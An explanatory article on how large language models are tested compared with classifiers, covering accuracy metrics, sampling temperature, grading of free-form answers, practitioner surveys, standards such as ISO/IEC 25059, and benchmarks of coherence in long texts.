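# What is tested in large language models beyond accuracy, and how it compares with testing classifiers

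## How classifiers are tested, and what changes when a model writes text

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People test a model by running it and looking for differences between what it does and what they need it to do. The best-studied case is the classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. People judge a classifier mainly by how often it picks the right label.

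Unlike a classifier, a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text. Accuracy still matters, but people who build products on LLMs also test whether the model invents facts, whether it follows instructions and whether it still works after an upgrade. In a 2025 survey by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, practitioners associated seven such properties more closely with LLMs than with other models. Most of the extra testing work comes from the form of the output, as a comparison with an ordinary classifier test shows.

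### One right answer per example

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual division of data into three parts. Training data are for fitting the model, validation data are for adjusting its settings, and test data are withheld until the end so that the model can't score well by memorising them. Each test example has one correct label, usually assigned beforehand by a person. Software engineers call a source of correct answers an oracle. Predictive programs often lack one, since nobody would need the program if they already had the answers. A labelled test set provides an oracle for a sample of cases.

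Suppose a spam filter faces 1,000 test messages, 100 of them spam. It catches 80 spam messages and misses 20, and it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. (The counts are those of the worked example by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*; the spam story is an illustration.) A confusion matrix sets the true labels against the filter's:

| | Filter: spam | Filter: not spam |
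|---|---|---|
| Actually spam | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Actually legitimate | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) |

The common metrics all come from these four counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all messages with the right label | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 0.890 |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are spam | 80 / (80 + 90) | 0.471 |
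| Recall | Share of spam that the filter flags | 80 / (80 + 20) | 0.800 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20) | 0.593 |

Although the filter's accuracy is 89%, more than half of the messages it flags are legitimate. A filter that never flags anything would get all 900 legitimate messages right and score 0.900, slightly higher than the real one. This problem grows as the class becomes rarer. In another of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, only 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that always predicts "negative" reaches an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives gets 0.949. Google gives the same warning in its course material for developers and calls the always-negative model useless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, correctly ranks the screening model higher, at 0.875 compared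 with 0.500 for the always-negative rule.

Precision also needs care because it depends on how common the positive class is. If the filter still has a recall of 0.8 and still passes 90% of legitimate mail, its precision is 0.889 when half the messages are spam and 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

Most classifiers compute a score for each label, often using softmax, a function that turns raw scores into numbers resembling probabilities. A person then sets a threshold, such as the score above which a message counts as spam. In a simulated test set of 2,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues got a recall of 0.780 and a precision of 0.700 at a threshold of 0.568. With the same scores, lowering the threshold to 0.280 raised recall to 0.950 but reduced precision to 0.353. Which threshold is better depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

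So even when testing a classifier, people can disagree about which number to report. But any two people who start with the same predictions, labels and threshold will get the same four counts in the confusion matrix.

### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

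$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step until it draws a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit.

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of about 0.67 at $T=1$. This rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

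Each step is therefore a kind of classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. But generating text takes many steps, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, too many for anyone to mark the right ones in advance.

Training partly determines which tokens a model treats as more probable. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering questions. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and human preferences. Developers train it on examples of good responses, and they also let it generate responses and reinforce the ones that human raters or an automatic check score well.

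The rest depends on the text the model receives. The user supplies a prompt, and the company that runs the application usually puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions on role, tone and limits. The text can also include other material, such as the contents of files. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends checking whether any files that GPT-6 Astra can read contain instructions that could influence its behaviour.

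A test score therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a set of settings. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show how much the prompt can matter in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They tested several models, now old, on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. In the other format, the prompt also lists the answer options. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% in the cloze format to 72.4% in the other, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Neither format is wrong, but reporting only one of them favours one of the models.

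Testers have often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness from the comparison, but several current models no longer allow this. OpenAI says developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities from calls to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and its *Release notes* (2026) warn that sending them to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

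### Where the four cells stop working

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading a response $R$ to a question $Q$ as deciding whether $R$ belongs to the set of correct answers $A_Q$. For a classifier, this set has one member, so grading means comparing two labels, but for an LLM it can contain an enormous number of paraphrases, and a test author will have written down only one of them.

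Marking an output as simply right or wrong is also too coarse for longer text. A ten-sentence summary may contain one false sentence, and how serious the error is depends on which sentence it is. The tester can split the text into separate claims or score it out of five, but either way someone has to decide what earns credit, a decision that a confusion matrix doesn't require.

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. If it gets a question right six times in ten, a single run records either a success or a failure, and either result is misleading. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build LLM products, cites earlier reports from teams whose tests gave different results when rerun. Running each test several times helps, but it costs more.

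A language model may also refuse, say that it doesn't know, or ask a question instead of answering. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. A basic classifier always returns a label, so its confusion matrix has no column for missing answers. Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 70% over all questions, or 87.5% over those it answered. A second model that answers everything and gets 75 right has a higher accuracy over all questions, but it gives 25 wrong answers instead of 10. Refusals can also be mistakes. Anthropic sorts them by category, and since September 2026 it has charged for refusals that come before any output only if they fall into one of three categories where it measures few false positives.

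Finally, the output may be an instruction to another program. An LLM working as an agent writes a request to search a database or send an email. If the tool is the developer's own, the application executes the request, according to OpenAI's guide. The request can have correct syntax but name the wrong customer. Reading it won't always reveal the mistake, so the tester may have to run it somewhere safe and inspect the result.

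### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

A right answer can be worded in many ways, which makes it hard to grade automatically. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of language model evaluation, because the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. They describe three ways around it: restricting the answers so that a machine can check them, having a model or formula grade them, or paying people to do it.

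Multiple choice is the most common form of restriction, and it turns the LLM back into a classifier. But picking an answer is a different task from producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to choose the right option with the question removed. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. This shows that the options alone contain a good deal of information about the answer, though it doesn't prove that models rely on this shortcut when they can see the question. On a filtered set of hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by over 20% when models had to write their own answers.

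Plain string comparison is a poor way to check free-form answers, because even in mathematics and science, whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may both be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Similarly, if the reference answer is "6.79 Nm" and the model writes "6.79", the model's answer is fine if the question asked for newton metres but incomplete if it left the unit open.

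Zhao and colleagues compared checkers on four collections of answers already labeled correct or incorrect. Exact matching agreed with the labels 57% of the time on average. Math-Verify, a library of hand-written rules for things like symbolic equality and numerical tolerance, agreed 66% of the time. Their own system, which combines a language model with rules derived from recurring errors, agreed 93% of the time. They examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand and traced 53 to ambiguity or labeling problems, leaving 27 real checker errors. Past a certain point, then, a better checker doesn't help much, because the labels themselves are in doubt.

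A model checks answers much more accurately when it is given a reference answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well different grading methods agreed with a rule-based ground truth. They used Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, while a far larger model judge scored 0.72 without one. Multiple-choice grading of the same material scored 0.26.

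This is strong evidence for matching answers against a reference, but it has limits. For the two natural-language benchmarks in their study, the researchers kept only questions that had a unique answer and made sense without the options, which removed more than half of the questions. They also didn't test whether a model could pass the check by giving vague or multiple answers. The method is also unsuited to some tasks. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, checking for the cycle is quick, while comparing the drawing with one reference graph is harder and would mark many correct answers wrong. Translation, summarisation and programming have the same problem.

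A checker that compares a model's response with a reference answer can be tested as a classifier. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for such checkers, treats the comparison as binary classification, in which the response is either consistent with the reference or not. The checker can therefore produce false positives and false negatives, and testing it, like testing other classifiers, requires a set of answers that somebody has already graded.

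### What matters, how to measure it, and what counts as passing

With a spam filter, it is easy to confuse the property that matters with the number used to measure it. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish four terms: the construct is the quality people care about, a measurement is a way of observing it, a metric is a measurement that produces a number, and the criterion is the pass mark. In their example, accuracy is the construct, F1 is the metric, and "F1 > 0.95" is the criterion.

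For an LLM, each of these takes a separate decision. Suppose a shop wants its chat assistant to handle refund questions correctly. The construct is correctness under the shop's refund policy. For the measurement, a staff member checks 200 answers against the policy and marks each one acceptable or not. The metric is the share marked acceptable, and the shop sets the pass mark at 95%. Any of the four choices can be wrong even if the others are sound. Staff may mark an answer acceptable because it is polite, or 95% may be far too low if the other 5% are promises of money the shop doesn't owe.

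The size of the test also matters for the pass mark. If 190 of the 200 answers are acceptable, the assistant scores exactly 95%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 91% to 97%. This interval, which Baygin and colleagues also use, is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion. Here it covers only the chance involved in which questions were asked, not any mistakes the reader made in marking the answers.

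People do mix these levels up. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues from before the LLM boom. When asked about their quality goals, practitioners in that study talked about perplexity, a metric computed from token probabilities.

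## What practitioners say they test

Perplexity is also one of the seven properties that respondents associated with LLMs in a survey by the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre for software research. The institute ran the survey in August and September 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It received 22 complete responses from people at several organisations, including a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company.

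The researchers asked an open-ended question about which properties people usually test, or should test, in machine-learning models, and whether each applied to traditional models, LLMs or both. They got 128 answers. One researcher grouped answers that meant roughly the same thing, so that accuracy, F1 and recall all became "predictive quality", and a second checked the groups. This produced 44 properties.

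Predictive quality was far ahead with 24 answers, about 19% of the total. "Inference quality" came next with 8, followed by bias and latency (how long the model takes to respond) with 7 each. Respondents placed 31 of the 44 properties (70%) with both kinds of model. They considered six (14%) more relevant to traditional models:

- latent variables, which are hidden quantities that a model infers
- meeting derived requirements, meaning those that the surrounding system imposes on the model
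- portability to other hardware or software
- interpretability
- repeatability
- data distribution

The remaining seven (16%) are the ones they considered more relevant to LLMs:

| Property | Rough meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | 1 |
| Confabulation | Whether the model presents false or unsupported content as true | 1 |
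| Controllability | How far people can determine what the model does | 1 |
| Output sanitisation | Checking, cleaning or blocking output before anyone receives it | 1 |
| Perplexity | How poorly the model predicts a given text | 1 |
| Coherence | How well the parts of a text fit together | 2 |
| Compatibility | Whether the model works with other software, and a new version works where the old one did | 2 |

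### Nine answers out of 128

The seven LLM properties are based on nine answers. Five of the properties come from a single answer each, so their place on the list depends on how one person classified them. The list for traditional models is no better supported, with eight answers for six properties. Of all 44 properties, 30 came up only once or twice.

One of the 22 respondents named calibration. If they were a random sample of practitioners, the Wilson interval for the share who would name it would run from about 1% to 22%. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. More than half of the respondents either were unfamiliar with quality attributes, the general term for such testable properties, or had only read about them.

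The answers are also ambiguous because the researchers asked what people do test "or should". Someone who answered "confabulation" might measure it every week or might only wish their team did. The results show which properties came to mind, which is weaker evidence of practice than a record of tests.

The grouping of answers also matters, because merging either of two related pairs of properties could have changed the lists. The first pair is "calibration" and "uncertainty", which had one answer each. Respondents associated calibration with LLMs and uncertainty with both kinds of model, although calibration is one way to check whether a model's expressed uncertainty is reliable. The second pair is "repeatability", which is on the traditional list, and "consistency", which is on the shared one. It is also strange that respondents associated repeatability mainly with traditional models, since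 LLMs are the ones whose answers vary between runs.

The researchers say that the split may reflect the respondents' experience and that all the properties could be relevant to both kinds of model, which seems right. The 70% figure also understates the overlap, because the shared properties include nearly all the popular ones. Of the 128 answers, 111 (87%) were for properties that respondents associated with both kinds of model.

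The seven properties are reasonable things to examine in an LLM, and each has a body of research behind it. But the survey can't establish that they are what LLM teams test most, or that people who build classifiers can ignore them.

### The list of 30 attributes

The open question was only part of the survey, whose main purpose was to get practitioners' views on a quality model that the institute's researchers had built. A quality model is a structured list of attributes that a team can use to decide what to require of software and how to test it. This one was for machine-learning components, meaning the trained model rather than the whole product around it.

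They started with 163 attributes from three standards documents and two earlier studies. They wrote each attribute on a card and sorted the cards into 80 groups, putting duplicates together. Next they kept the groups that someone could test on the model alone, without the finished product. After several rounds of writing definitions and merging, they had 30 attributes in seven categories:

| Category | Attributes |
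|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
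| Responsible AI | Compliance, fairness, inclusivity, and consideration of economic, health and safety, and societal and ethical risks |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

This list includes three of the six traditional properties (portability, interpretability and repeatability) but none of the seven LLM properties. Some of the seven are related to items on the list. For example, confabulation is a failure of functional correctness, and replaceability covers part of compatibility. Calibration has no obvious counterpart. Despite its name, the "confidence" category refers to information that gives people insight into a model and its outputs.

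The gap may arise partly from the distinction between a model and a product. Scalability was among the most common answers to the open question, with five mentions. The researchers had already removed it from their list, however, because it depends mostly on the infrastructure that runs the model. The same argument could apply to output sanitisation, since separate software often checks the output after the model generates it.

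The researchers cite the 70% overlap as evidence that their quality model suits LLMs as well as traditional models. The overlap is weak evidence, because it describes the properties that respondents came up with, which only partly match the 30 attributes. A better argument is that the researchers could assign all 128 answers to their seven broad categories. Most answers fell under confidence or continued operation. No answer under behaviour analysis was only about LLMs, and none under security and privacy was only about traditional models.

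Respondents also rated the 30 attributes for importance and difficulty of testing, both on five-point scales. The five rated most important were reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness. Resistance to malicious use was rated hardest to test, followed by resilience. Replaceability was among the five rated least important, although many LLM teams in other studies complain about upgrades that break their products.

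When asked about remaining difficulties, respondents most often mentioned that results depend on the data and, mainly for LLMs, a lack of established right answers. One respondent pointed out that a team using someone else's LLM usually doesn't know what was in the training data, so the team can't be sure the test questions are new to the model.

### How product teams judge their output

Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on models that other companies had trained. The researchers sorted the answers into ten practices. Four are ways of running tests, three are ways of designing them, and three are organisational work such as agreeing on terms and arguing for resources.

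Twelve of the 19 practitioners began with what they called "vibe checks", trying out the system and relying on intuition. These checks can be quite methodical. One person building a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, recorded the results in a large spreadsheet, and marked each line out of ten for whether it sounded like a real person speaking. Seventeen people collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen used automated tests, but only three had a model judge, an LLM that grades output. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran the large benchmark suites on their own products, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

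The properties these teams test are often more specific than anything on the institute's list. One team defined "appropriate" as having a tone and persona that suit the context, and another defined "useful" as saving money or improving quality. A third team met to find out what everyone meant by quality. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the engineers meant something else. They settled on groundedness, which is whether the customer's own documents support the answer. The participant who described this said the team chose groundedness because the others rejected it least.

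That team had agreed on a property to test but didn't know what to do with the score. The same participant asked colleagues what would happen if groundedness came out at 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product over a bad result. The colleagues promised only to watch the trend. Van der Maden and colleagues call this problem the "results-actionability gap", and 17 of the 19 participants described some form of it.

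They give two main reasons. Some results are too vague to act on. When a test user finds a chatbot patronising, for example, the team knows that something is wrong but not whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies. Other results are precise but hard to trace to a cause. If a product searches a set of documents and passes what it finds to an LLM, a low score could come from the search, the prompt, the temperature, the model or some combination. One participant said that finding the cause can require a separate set of tests.

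Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks may be a necessary response to how LLMs behave, so researchers should help teams do them better instead of trying to replace them. The practitioners they interviewed found these checks useful, but the study didn't test whether teams that rely on them release better products than teams that rely on metrics.

### Earlier evidence

The emphasis on correctness predates LLM products. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning testing by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 38.7% of the research papers dealt with testing correctness. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 19% of answers about predictive quality in the institute's survey, because it counts papers rather than written answers.

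In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied how teams at Microsoft coped with adding LLMs to existing products. They interviewed 26 people, then emailed a questionnaire to 12,878 employees who had contributed to projects containing LLM code. Only 332 (under 3%) replied, and 182 of those answered the part about LLMs. With so few replies, people with strong feelings about the subject may well be overrepresented.

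One interviewee said that the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times. This is the problem of deciding what counts as a right answer, as it looks to a programmer. The survey figures that Nahar and colleagues attach to some of the reported problems show where else teams struggled:

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Manual testing is common but slow and laborious | 76.6% |
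| Tests that use LLMs as graders are unreliable | 65.6% |
| Outputs vary between runs, and the model invents things | 57.7% |
| Teams choose metrics ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Teams lack proper ways of evaluating | 36.3% |

In later work, Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these numbers. They cite the first as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, and the last as the share of teams that have proper evaluation. In the original table, both figures accompany descriptions of problems, so they are almost certainly the shares of respondents who reported those problems.

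More than half of the Microsoft respondents reported trouble with varying outputs and invented content (third row). Yet a year later, only one of the 128 answers in the institute's survey mentioned confabulation, and only two mentioned repeatability. The most likely explanation is the difference in method. People report a problem when they see it described, while an open question captures only what they think of at the time. A low count in the institute's survey is therefore poor evidence that a property doesn't matter in practice.

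### Teams that run agents

Agents are harder to test because they take several steps and may act on other systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted from April to November 2025. Its main analysis of the survey is limited to 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot phase.

According to the survey's summary, 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from a question answered by 31 respondents, who could select several methods. Twenty-three selected human checking, 16 selected model judges, and 13 selected rule-based checks. The 74% therefore shows how many teams use human checking, but gives little evidence of how many rely on it more than on any other method. Its Wilson interval runs from about 57% to 86%.

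The interviews support the broader claim that people remain central. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had humans review the output. In some cases the judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-confidence responses along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, nobody would notice when the judge gave a high confidence score but was wrong.

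In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams (75%) used no formal benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One wrote its whole set from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

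Pan and colleagues found several reasons why benchmarks are rare. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that customises its agent for each client would need a different benchmark for each one. Feedback can also be slow. A team can check a coding agent's work by running the software's tests, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait.

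When teams can't test a property well, they often restrict the agent so that failures do less harm. Some agents can read a system but not change it, and others work in an isolated copy until their output passes a set of checks. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure is from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and it may have changed a lot since. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

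Their survey also asked which type of challenge was the greatest, and 11 of the 29 people who answered chose "core technical performance", a broad category that includes reliability, robustness, scalability and speed. This fits the institute's survey, whose respondents rated reliability among the most important attributes. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups came from different places, but both samples are small.

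### What the standards list

Standards bodies have also tried to define which properties an AI system should have. In June 2023, the international standards organisation published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO, 2023), which extends ISO/IEC 25010, a general quality model for software, to AI systems.

arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, shows how the two fit together. The general model has nine main characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The AI standard adds more specific ones under some of these headings, such as robustness under reliability and transparency under interaction capability. It also changes the definition of functional correctness, on the grounds that AI systems don't usually give correct results in all circumstances.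 This is a notable concession, because it means that a system can meet the standard's idea of correctness while still making some mistakes.

Two of the seven LLM properties have a counterpart here. Compatibility is a main characteristic of the general model, and the AI standard adds "user controllability". The other five don't appear by name. The institute's researchers object instead that the standard mixes properties of a whole system with properties of a model. Someone who builds only the model can't test the system properties.

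A second edition is under way. National standards bodies could vote on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, according to its European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). The draft adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for the quality of AI services, which covers, for example, tracing decisions and adapting to users' needs. None of the main changes is specific to systems that write text. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the new edition as a draft, with voting closed. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date, and the 2023 edition remains in force until the new one appears.

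ISO/IEC 25059 contains names and definitions, which van der Maden and colleagues call constructs. The measurements are in a companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, which ISO is also revising.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has instead written a guide to carrying out tests. It released the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, and no final version appears to have followed.

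The guide focuses on models' capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. It covers only automated benchmarks, which most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't use. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. But a ready-made benchmark saves these resources only if it measures what the team cares about, and the interviewed teams often found that none did.

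Other guidance also has gaps. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026) set out best practices for evaluators in a document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The document refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, for the particular difficulties of testing agents. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, and even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

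## Coherence, and grading by people and by models

Coherence, one of the seven properties that the institute's respondents associated with LLMs, is how well the parts of a text fit together and agree with each other. A tester can't look up a text's coherence in an answer key, so a person or another model has to read and grade the text. Testers grade tone, helpfulness and most other qualities of free text the same way.

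### Three levels of coherence

At the smallest scale, coherence means that each sentence connects with the ones around it. Under the grading instructions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences about long answers, an answer "should not just be a heap of related information" but should build up, sentence by sentence, into an account of its topic. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) assesses these connections using both the people and objects that a text keeps mentioning and the relations between its sentences, such as cause or contrast.

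In a long document, every sentence can follow from the last while the whole contradicts itself. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, tested AI agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. In the finance tasks, they found reports that gave the size of a market as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. *Thomson* (2026) turns this kind of coherence into a score by splitting a response into claims and comparing related claims in pairs. A pair that conflicts counts five times as heavily as a pair that agrees, because a few contradictions bother readers more than many consistent statements please them. (Testers also split answers into claims to look for false statements, which is a separate problem, since a coherent text can be entirely false.)

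The third level is a long conversation or task. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta tests agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Typical failures include asking for information the customer has already given, contradicting an earlier commitment, and not noticing that a customer is repeating a question because the answers don't help. A grader who reads one reply at a time will miss all of these.

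Coherence does not apply to a classifier's output, because a single label has no parts that could conflict. The closest case is probably a classifier that labels each frame of a video and calls the same animal a cat in one frame and a dog in the next. But the tester can mark each frame right or wrong on its own, and a classifier that gets every frame right is therefore consistent.

### Comparing words with a reference

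The oldest automatic way to grade open text is to count the words it shares with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

Suppose the reference is "The shop will refund your order within five days." The reply "The shop will not refund your order within five days" contains all nine words of the reference, so its word-level ROUGE recall is 100%. The reply "You will get your money back in five days at most" means nearly the same thing but contains only four of the reference's words, so its recall is 44%. BLEU also scores the first reply higher, even though it contradicts the reference.

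This weakness gets worse with longer and freer text, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which BLEU and ROUGE correlated only weakly with human judgments of long texts. Overlap scores remain useful when the wording itself matters, but they measure coherence poorly, because reversing the order of the sentences in a summary could leave its score almost unchanged.

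Some formulas score a text without comparing it to a reference text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares human and model stories on five such measures, including how long characters stay in the story. The human stories got the highest combined score. However, a character can appear throughout a story and still change names halfway through, so these measures don't replace a reader.

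### Asking people

A rating scale needs a description of each score, or raters will use the numbers differently. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which deals with Russian-language models, uses a scale from 0 to 2. For fiction, 0 means disconnected parts and obvious contradictions, and 2 means each part follows naturally from the one before. The scale makes an exception for illogical elements that the user asked for, as in theatre of the absurd.

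Alternatively, raters can read two texts and pick the better one. This is often easier than choosing a number, but it produces only wins and losses. The Elo system, from chess, converts these into ratings. In its usual form, a text source rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and each win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used this method for twelve text generators and a set of real texts, with 41 to 49 comparisons per generator. The raters read 35-word extracts, which kept the work manageable but meant they couldn't judge coherence over longer passages.

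People also disagree, and the raw rate of agreement can be misleading because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 60% of answers and agree on 80% of them. By chance, they would both pass 36% and both fail 16%, so $p_e$ is 0.52 and kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. If both raters passed 90% of answers, chance agreement would be 82%, so the same 80% agreement would be slightly below chance and kappa would be about −0.11.

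In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), people rated passages that models had written to fill gaps in narratives. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.717 for coherence, meaning how smoothly a passage joined the text on either side, but only 0.490 for consistency with the whole narrative. Raters apparently find it harder to agree about consistency, perhaps because they have to remember more.

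Cohen's kappa is suitable when the same two raters grade every item. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger panels giving pass-or-fail verdicts, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing or when a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 should count more than one between 4 and 5. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers deliberately, so the share in the whole field may differ.

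Caban also objects to a common scale on which a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial". The scale was developed for human raters in behavioural research, and there is no particular reason the same threshold should be good enough for deciding whether to release an AI system.

### Asking another model

A model judge gets the text it will grade and a rubric, which is a set of written scoring instructions. The rubric in *LFQA-HP-1M* defines coherence and then gives three steps: identify the main points of the question, check whether the answer covers them in a clear and logical order, and output a score from 1 to 5.

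Judges can recognise severe incoherence. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), researchers damaged texts in nine ways, and two judging methods detected all nine at the highest severity. Ordinary text is harder to judge because the differences are smaller. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with human ratings of 360 dialogues between users and coding agents. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements, was 0.70 for naturalness but 0.51 for coherence.

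Even so, when human ratings showed a significant difference in coherence between two systems, the judge ranked them in the same order 84.3% of the time. Averaging over many dialogues removes some of a judge's errors, so the judge can rank systems fairly well even if its individual scores are unreliable.

*SKG-Eval* (2026) found that scores from standard automatic evaluators matched human scores less well as conversations grew longer. The paper's own system did better by storing earlier claims in a graph and looking them up. In one conversation, it caught an assistant that first described compound interest as growing linearly and later as growing exponentially.

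### Long stories, games and shops

Li and colleagues built ConStory-Bench to test coherence across long documents. It has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then looks in each story for passages that might conflict, in areas such as timeline, characters and factual details. It compares these passages in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction it finds. Since a longer story has more room for mistakes, the main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

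| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern of errors may hold for longer. The contradicted fact typically appeared 15–30% of the way through a story, and the contradiction at 40–60%.

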